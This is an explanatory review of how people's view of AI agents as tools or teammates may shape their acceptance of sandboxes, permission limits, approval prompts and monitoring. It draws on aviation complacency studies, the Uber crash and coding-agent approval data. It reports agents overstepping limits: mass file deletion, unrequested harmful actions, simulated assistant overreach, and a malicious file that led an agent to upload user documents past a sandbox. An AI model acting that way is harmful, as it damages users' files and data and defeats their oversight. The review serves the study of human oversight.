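# Tool or teammate: how people's view of AI agents affects their acceptance of containment

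## What it means to contain an agent, and to see it as a tool or a teammate

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, while a plain chatbot only answers in text. Because these actions can do damage directly, the companies that build agents and the people who use them limit what agents can do and check what they have done. Containment means these limits and checks. Some people see an agent as a tool, while others see it as a teammate or even a companion. How they see it may affect how willing they are to confine an agent, check its work and switch it off.

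Suppose a software developer has asked a coding agent to tidy up a project, and it requests permission to run a command that deletes a folder of old files. If she thinks of the agent as software, she may check the command as she would any other deletion script, by reading it, looking at what the folder holds, and making sure a backup exists. If she thinks of it as a colleague who has done good work all week, checking may seem unnecessary or slightly rude. The effect could also be the reverse, because people often approve requests from ordinary software without reading them, while a careful manager reads what a new colleague is about to delete.

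Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent in Claude Code, the coding product of the AI company Anthropic, had deleted 48,000 files by mistake in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributed the loss to a kind of link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another. If a folder contains such a link, deleting it can also delete files stored elsewhere, even when the folder looks small and disposable.

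### The measures and what they cost

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent's actions cannot reach anything outside. According to Anthropic's product documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code has two boundaries, one around the file system and one around the network. Anthropic's engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, explains that the agent may read files, may write only inside the project's workspace, and has no network access by default. This inconveniences the developer whenever a task needs something outside the sandbox, such as a software library to download.

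Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Any failure while the virtual machine started up made the product unusable, and Anthropic later moved the agent's control program outside, keeping only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also could not use their monitoring software to see what happened inside the virtual machine. Even an isolated agent needs some outside connections, which attackers can exploit. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox had to leave open for the product to work. Anthropic has since closed that route.

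Permission limits work on a smaller scale, by giving the agent access to some files, accounts and tools and not to others. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent should have the least privilege its function needs, and never broad or unrestricted access. Their examples of bad practice include a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings. In a hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, on the day it deploys the agent. Limiting permissions causes friction because somebody has to work out what the agent needs, and revise the answer when the job changes.

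An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Each prompt takes a few seconds to read, but the interruption is worse for work that needs concentration. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone does not show that users were careless, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

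Monitoring means watching the agent at work or keeping a log of its actions, and review means inspecting what it has produced before anyone uses it. Both take up the time of a person who delegated the task to save time. Review also takes skill. A developer can read the code an agent has written, but an office worker often cannot judge the commands behind a finished spreadsheet. Shutdown is the simplest measure to describe, but it may leave a job half done, and on some products it cannot be used precisely.

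Users can apply these measures only as far as the vendor allows. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nine agents had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that ran on their own had no documented stop option, and some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once. Five agents offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. The index covers only what companies documented, so some agents may have had controls it doesn't list, and products have changed since.

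Anthropic's engineers use "containment" only for hard boundaries such as the sandbox, and call human approval "supervision". The wider sense of containment covers both, but the distinction matters here because a user's view of the agent can affect them differently. A sandbox restricts the agent however the user feels about it, so those feelings can matter only when somebody decides whether to turn the sandbox on or grant an exception. An approval prompt or a review is only as effective as the attention the user gives it, so warm feelings towards the agent could weaken it without anyone changing a setting.

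The measures also substitute for one another. When Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. A developer who approves fewer actions by hand after such a change has not become more trusting, and may be working with a more tightly contained agent. Counts of how often people check therefore mean little unless we know what other limits were in place.

### Roles, minds and trust

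A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system is, what it can do and how it will behave. People build it from experience and existing beliefs, and a wrong one can lead to serious mistakes. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a project's .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out. That user may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company. They also complain that their field uses the term "mental model" loosely. Some studies examine mental models through interviews and others through drawings or prediction tests, which makes the results hard to compare.

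Part of a person's mental model of an AI is role perception, or what they take the AI to be. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like". About 10% of the answers described a tool, 8% an assistant or employee, and 2% a friend. Others named a brain, a search engine, a child or a genie. Over the period, comparisons to assistants and friends became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The answers describe AI in general and were mostly collected before agents were widely used, so they are better evidence of the range of roles people have in mind than of how people see coding agents today.

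Nor does one person necessarily hold to one role. *From Correctness to Collaboration*, a study of software developers, describes users who adopted a "partner" mindset when they felt less knowledgeable than the agent and treated it (*From Correctness to Collaboration*, 2025)

 as a sophisticated tool, or a junior partner at best, when the expertise was on their own side.

Role presentation is what an employer, vendor or experimenter calls the AI, whatever the user believes. Some firms introduce agents to their staff as "AI employees", but the staff may still think of them as software. A vendor can also use the human role to argue against limits on agents. Many websites publish a file, robots.txt, that tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. Staufer and colleagues record that the AI company Perplexity defended agents that ignore such files by saying that AI assistants "work just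 like a human assistant".

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. Mind perception is a narrower term for the attribution of mental states, which psychologists usually divide into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 26 entities. The AI systems among them got low to moderate scores for agency and low scores for experience, and participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. So a person can sincerely call an agent a teammate without believing that it feels anything.

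Trust is easy to confuse with reliance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act unchecked. Trust guides reliance, but workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. A developer with a deadline may approve an agent's work without checking it, even if she does not trust the agent.

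Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Either can waste time. As a made-up example, suppose that checking an action takes two minutes and always catches a mistake, and that a missed mistake takes an hour to repair. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2/60, or about 3.3%.

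Suppose an agent deletes 100 files, 5 of them wrongly, and each deletion takes 2 minutes to check and each mistake an hour to repair. Checking every deletion takes 200 minutes, while checking none leads to 300 minutes of repairs. A developer who believes the error rate is 1% will skip the checks and lose 100 minutes through overtrust. If the same agent renames 100 files with a true error rate of 1%, skipping the checks leads to only 60 minutes of repairs. But a developer who believes the rate is 10% will spend 200 minutes checking everything and lose 140 through distrust. The same person could make both mistakes. Whether to check also depends on the stakes. If a wrong deletion took an eight-hour day to repair, checking would save time at any error rate above roughly 0.4%, and a developer who knew the agent's exact error rate could still check too little by underestimating the repair time.

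### Accepting AI and accepting limits on it

Most surveys of attitudes to AI measure acceptance of AI, by asking whether people trust it or would use it. Cheng and colleagues asked about both, and found that people's metaphors for AI, with the warmth, competence and human likeness these implied, helped predict both answers. Acceptance of containment means supporting limits on an agent, or actually using them, and is possible whether or not someone trusts AI or would use it. An enthusiast who runs agents all day might refuse to work without a sandbox, or might switch it off because it slows her down. Someone who refuses to use agents may want strict limits on everybody else's. A finding that people who see AI as a friend are keener to adopt it therefore doesn't show whether they would object to containing it.

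Even a direct question about limits can mislead, because people have different limits in mind. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared early posts in two Reddit communities, one for people who deploy the agent framework OpenClaw and one for people interested in Moltbook, a social network for agents. Both communities discussed human control, but OpenClaw users meant permissions, execution boundaries and ways to undo damage, while the Moltbook community discussed it in terms of trust, identity and whether an agent's words should carry authority. The sample was small, covering about a week of activity, and a single analyst sorted the topics into themes. Still, two people who agree on a questionnaire that "humans should stay in control" may want quite different measures.

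Saying you support containment is also different from using it. A developer can sincerely tell an interviewer that every deletion needs a human decision and then approve the next one without reading it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, reports that how closely practitioners monitored an agent varied with time and fatigue as well as with trust and the risk of the task, which may help explain this gap.

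An organisation's policy is also distinct from individual acceptance. Where an administrator fixes the boundary, as Anthropic recommend for users who cannot judge commands themselves, users will appear perfectly compliant in the logs, though they may resent the boundary or not know that it exists. Their compliance is then evidence of the administrator's choice, not their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also treats containment as a decision for the organisation. It advises that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

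### Four effects that seeing a colleague might have

Seeing an agent as a teammate might lead people to check its work less. This argument assumes that people trust an agent more when they see it as a teammate, that they check less when they trust more, and that the agent has not also become more reliable. Lee and See lend some support to the second assumption, since they describe trust as taking the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical. The best evidence for the whole argument would be an experiment in which everyone receives the same work with the same planted errors, half are told that a tool produced it and half that a teammate did, and the teammate group catches fewer errors. A large experiment in which both groups caught the same number of errors would count against the argument.

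Observations from ordinary work are much weaker evidence here. The developers in *From Correctness to Collaboration* saw the agent as a partner mainly when it knew more than they did. If this is true of users generally, those who see a partner are also the least able to check its work, and their lack of expertise could cause both the view and the unchecked errors. People also under-check machines that nobody sees as colleagues, a finding known as automation complacency. Lax checking of a "teammate" therefore shows an effect of the role only if people check a tool more carefully.

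Sympathy might lead people to object to limits. The argument is that a colleague has feelings or interests, that confining or shutting down such a being can wrong it, and that people resist doing wrong. The first premise is doubtful because the participants in Ladak and colleagues' study saw little feeling in AI systems, although they rated every system above a rock when asked whether it could be treated rightly or wrongly. Evidence for the argument would be people declining to switch an agent off, or voting against restrictions, and giving the agent's interests as their reason. The reason matters because a user who opposes a shutdown may simply want to keep a useful product. If people's moral concern for an agent rose but their support for limits did not change, the argument would fail at its last step. The argument is also more plausible for some measures than for others, since deleting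 an agent may trouble a person who has no qualms about denying it network access.

Fear would have the opposite effect. A colleague plans and acts without instruction, but anything that can plan can also work against its user, and people want limits on whatever threatens them. In a series of experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) found that describing an AI as autonomous raised the perceived threat of AI more than describing it as able to feel did. The six agencies warn that an attacker who compromises an agent can use it as an insider threat, the security term for a trusted member of staff who does harm from within.

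To confirm the argument, a study would have to show that people choose tighter permissions for an agent when told that it acts on its own, with its abilities held constant. If fear only made people avoid agents, that would be evidence about their acceptance of AI, not of containment. If people reported more fear but left the permissions unchanged, the argument would hold for attitudes but not for behaviour.

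Seeing an agent as a teammate may not change how it is contained, because colleagues are supervised too. Companies give employees access only to the systems they need, have a second programmer review code, and require two signatures on large payments, usually without offending anybody. A manager who applies these practices to an agent will contain it about as well as one who sees it as equipment. This seems sound for permission limits and review, which have close counterparts among people, but much less so for a sealed virtual machine or an off switch, which have none. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents. A manager could therefore supervise an agent exactly as she would a good employee and still not contain it enough.

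Evidence for this last argument is the hardest to get, because it predicts no difference. A small study could miss a real difference, so the test has to be large enough to rule out any difference of practical importance. The average could also stay the same even if the label changed almost everyone's behaviour. Among people told that an agent is their teammate, some might check it less because they trust it, while as many others check it more because it frightens them. To distinguish this from the label having no effect, researchers would have to measure trust, sympathy and fear in the same people whose checking they record.

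## How people monitor automation they regard as equipment

To tell whether people check AI agents carelessly because they see them as colleagues, we first need to know how well people check machines they regard as equipment. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where pilots have long supervised autopilots and warning systems. People show automation complacency only if they check less well than the machine's error rate and the stakes warrant.

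### The flight simulation experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how many of the missed malfunctions the participants noticed.

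The experiment also varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants with constant reliability were noticing a substantially smaller share of the failures than those with alternating reliability.

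When people only had to monitor the systems, they noticed failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference. The failures were therefore easy enough to see. People missed them when they had other work to do and the automation's reliability stayed constant. The automation was one function of a cockpit simulation, so participants had little reason to think of it as a colleague.

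Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded in a research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Similarly, they found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Employers therefore cannot rely on experienced staff or reminders to be careful to solve the problem.

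### When a check is worth its cost

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more, so we need a standard for how much checking is enough. In the previous section's file-deletion example, we assumed that a check always catches a mistake, but few real checks do.

Let *p* be the probability that the machine has made an error, *d* the probability that a check catches an error if there is one, and *C* the cost of the check. Let *L* be the loss avoided by catching an error in time, after subtracting the cost of fixing it. A check avoids that loss only when there is an error and the person finds it, so its average benefit is *p* × *d* × *L*. Checking pays when

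*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

In an invented example, a clerk uses scanning software that misreads one in 200 invoice amounts. Checking an amount against the paper invoice takes a minute and catches 80% of the misreadings. If the invoices are small expense claims, catching a misreading early saves 30 minutes of corrections. A check therefore saves an average of 0.005 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.12 minutes, or about seven seconds, which is far less than the minute it takes. The clerk is right to skip it, although some wrong amounts will get through.

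Now suppose the invoices are for large supplier payments, and recovering a wrong payment takes two working days, or 960 minutes. The same one-minute check saves 0.005 × 0.8 × 960 = 3.84 minutes on average, so skipping it is a mistake, even though the software is as accurate as before. But if the paper is so faint that the check catches only 20% of misreadings, it saves 0.96 minutes, slightly less than it takes. The clerk then needs a better way of checking, because more diligence with the old one would not help much.

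People can also decide how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models early checks as catching the obvious errors, while deeper checks require more demanding work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to reveal an error. In one of his examples, finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

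Overtrust and distrust both waste time, but in the same example overtrust wastes far more. A worker who thinks a fairly unreliable system is ten times as reliable as it is will finish each task about 12 minutes sooner, but once somebody has dealt with the additional errors, the average loss is 33.5 minutes per task. Underestimating reliability by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. It is also hard for the worker to establish that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, somebody would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

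Checking also helps people learn how reliable the system is, a benefit the formula leaves out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as agents improve, checking becomes less useful for catching frequent errors and more useful for keeping people's trust in line with the agent's performance. A person who stops checking because a system has become reliable may not notice when it gets worse.

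The formula also assumes that the person who checks bears the loss. An employee who skims a report saves time, but an error she misses may harm a customer months later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that shallow code review can be rational, even for a reviewer who intends to be careful, if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Higher pay could offset this, but according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Reviewers must then put effort into reading output that is almost always correct.

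### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argued that using the term amounts to blaming the operator for missing a signal when the real fault may be a badly designed system. A person who watches several instruments can look at only one at a time. If one of them seldom fails, a sensible operator will seldom look at it, and may miss a failure between looks. The clerk who rightly skips the expense claims will likewise miss some misreadings.

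The 1993 experiment partly answers this objection. If the groups with constant high and constant low reliability were of similar size, their automation failed on average about as often as the automation that alternated between the two levels. The number of failures would then not explain why the alternating group noticed a larger share of them. But the changes in reliability may have alerted that group to a problem, and participants with steady automation may have had good reason to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks. The experiment shows that steady performance makes people notice a smaller share of failures, but not that they checked the automation less often than they should have.

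A better reply to Moray is to record where people look and compare that with what the task requires. A fatal crash in 2018 left such a record. On the evening of 18 March, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and the automation, and to take over in an emergency.

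The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the history of her movements, so it never predicted her path correctly. When it determined, 1.2 seconds before the impact, that a collision was imminent, avoiding one required harder braking than its design allowed, and the system relied on the operator to act.

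She was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car showed that she looked down towards it for nearly a third of the trip, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the collision.

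Moray's objection does not apply to this operator. Data from the car's tablet showed that she was not using it, so no other instrument was competing for her attention. Watching the road would have done little more than bore her, and a missed hazard could kill somebody, so checking would have been worthwhile even if the automation very rarely made errors. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

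The investigators nevertheless put part of the blame on the design of the system and the organisation around it, as Moray would have. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings, which would have shown them that operators were using their phones. When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car again and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

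The crash shows that making monitoring someone's only task is not enough to keep their attention on it, though we cannot tell from one crash how common this is. People in the simulation monitored well when they had no other task, but they did it for only two hours, whereas Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. The operator had little to do and brought a second task of her own. The investigators attributed her failure to distraction, complacency and poor supervision, without needing to suppose that she saw the car as a colleague.

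### Checking the work of current AI systems

The cockpit experiments are more than 30 years old, and their automation did one narrow job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing suggestions also apply to agents that act on their own. The closest recent test is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect, an error the checks did not catch, in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

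Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round of three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). Most had not knowingly accepted a risk, since in 79% of the missed cases with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Some of the missed defects could still reflect a reasonable decision to save effort, and one participant said that the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more.

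In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but they often did not test for the right problem. One task asked for a program to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. In the earlier formula, the weak point was often *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, and counting how often people check would not have revealed this.

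Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them and advanced programmers 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Even the advanced group, which had only seven members, left over 40% unfixed, which fits the older conclusion that experts are not immune.

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues also offers a tentative parallel to the effect of changing reliability in the flight simulation. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Unlike the 1993 experiment, the study did not compare a more reliable agent with a less reliable one. Its agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so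 the result suggests that people can miss errors even without a long run of good performance to reassure them.

People miss errors in other kinds of AI output too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that users reading a detailed record of an agent's steps overlooked small errors with important effects. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors the researchers planted and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught only 55% of the largest errors, in which the rating was four points off.

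The effort a check takes also matters with current systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors, so what people think of AI can affect how they check it. But someone can think highly of a tool without seeing it as a colleague.

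Overestimating a writer's reliability can be enough to make a reviewer check less carefully, as Lijo showed in an experiment with an AI reviewer. The reviewer could check nine figures in each AI-written brief against company filings. When it was told the writer's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it was told a rate ten times too low for the same writer, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment had no human participants, so it is not direct evidence about people.

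Weak monitoring and declining attention to approval prompts are therefore not, on their own, evidence of anthropomorphism. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) while working with an AI introduced simply as a coding agent. The study did not establish whether any of them privately thought of it as a partner. But if users of an "AI colleague" missed 61% of comparable defects, that would be no reason to blame the word "colleague". An experiment comparing the two labels would have to give both groups the same planted errors, the same workload, an equally easy way to check and the same earlier experience of the AI's performance.

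## What users of coding agents do with approval prompts

Coding agents have produced a much larger record of people supervising a machine than the cockpit experiments did. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default prompted users for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March.

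Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no prompts at all. About 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can delete files or install software. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let some of these commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. The 97% figure excludes every action these users had exempted.

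OpenAI noticed the same habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users gave the agent full access, wrote overly broad rules, or approved commands without fully understanding them. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said that they read prompts carefully, and 13 said that they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

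A reviewer can approve almost everything and still stop most of the dangerous requests, so none of this proves that the approvals were mistakes. OpenAI has a separate AI agent that reviews requests in place of the user, and it approves about 99% of them. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the agent denied seven. But in a test with artificial cases of harmful actions that went beyond the user's request, it denied 90.3%.

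If one request in 200 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.5%, while a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. Because these rates are so close, finding out whether people read prompts requires showing them a request known to be dangerous.

### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of these plans, but only 3% of requests to take a single action. The same agent makes both requests, which suggests that the prompts themselves explain much of why users approve single actions so often. If users approved these actions because they saw the agent as a trusted colleague and felt awkward about questioning it, they should also hesitate to reject its plans.

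Users may care more about what is in a plan than about individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A plan mostly covers what to do. A developer who wants a web page to load faster will have a view on whether to shrink the images or rewrite the database, but perhaps none on which command lists the image files.

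Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that, of the different kinds of approval request, plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information. Requests to run a single command are the most common and give the least, often just the command itself on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that prompts in 31 of 290 incident reports were uninformative because they showed commands but not their effects on the user's files. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without prompts, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session.

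But the gap between 39% and 3% may not mean that users pay more attention to plans, because a plan combines many decisions. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and users object to each step 3% of the time, as they do with single commands. If the objections are independent, users will object to 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans. The match is a coincidence, since real plans vary in length and their steps are not commands, but the example shows that users could reject far more plans than prompts without reading the plans any more carefully. The figures are still evidence against a general reluctance to contradict the agent.

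### The test with a dangerous command

To compare human review with an automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

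The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, uses a second AI model to decide whether an action may go ahead. The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

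| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These testers rarely noticed dangers that auto mode missed, so their weak check added little to it. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused just 5.2% of the commands that auto mode let through, where a second opinion was most needed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. The size of this difference is uncertain because the 5.2% represents only six commands.

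The table does not include harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably did not get its score that way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that, in an earlier test, the system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own work.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. We would expect this from habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that a person has seen many times. Long before coding agents existed, researchers had similarly reported that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate, according to work cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026).

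But habituation during the session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from other work, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to care. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

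The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval would not have harmed them. Developers working on their own projects might read more carefully, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful too. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result. It published the experiment in a post that justified a new default and advertised that teams using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The software developer Willison (2026) responded to that post in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreeing that constant confirmation requests do not produce safe behaviour but wanting more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions.

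Records from real projects support the experiment's result, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. These users had their own work at stake, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

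### When people refuse more

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They refused some kinds of overreach much more often than others. Twenty-seven stopped the assistant from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

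Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach. People who often see questionable requests have reason to keep reading them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a series of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work, where most requests are probably harmless.

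The information in a prompt also affects whether users approve it. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. When the prompt gave a short description of the action, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. Approvals of safe requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 87.5%.

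Participants took longer to judge the fuller prompt, with a median of 38.6 seconds against 16.3 for the short one. For a developer who answers 100 prompts a day, that would add about 37 minutes. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the risk. Hossain and colleagues also tried a version that summarised the combined effect of the agent's steps. Participants approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with it and decided a little faster than with the log, but the study was too small to establish that the summary prevented more unsafe approvals.

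### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it stops.

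The rise in automatic approval could reflect growing complacency. After hundreds of uneventful sessions, people may come to believe that checking is unnecessary, much as they did with steady automation in the flight simulation. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work going rather than from growing trust.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. A beginner approves each step in advance, so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The experienced user's approach can be sensible in software development, because developers can test code and usually undo a bad change. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 16,118 episodes from real coding sessions in which a developer objected to something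 the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the result was extra effort or lost trust, not irreversible damage. But the study could not count mistakes that developers never noticed, and complacent users would miss more of them.

Independent data confirm that users of coding agents are not passive. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work after 45.7% of turns. They objected about as often when the agent wrote almost all the code as when they wrote it themselves. Yet code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code written by people. Frequent objections therefore do not mean that users catch the most important problems.

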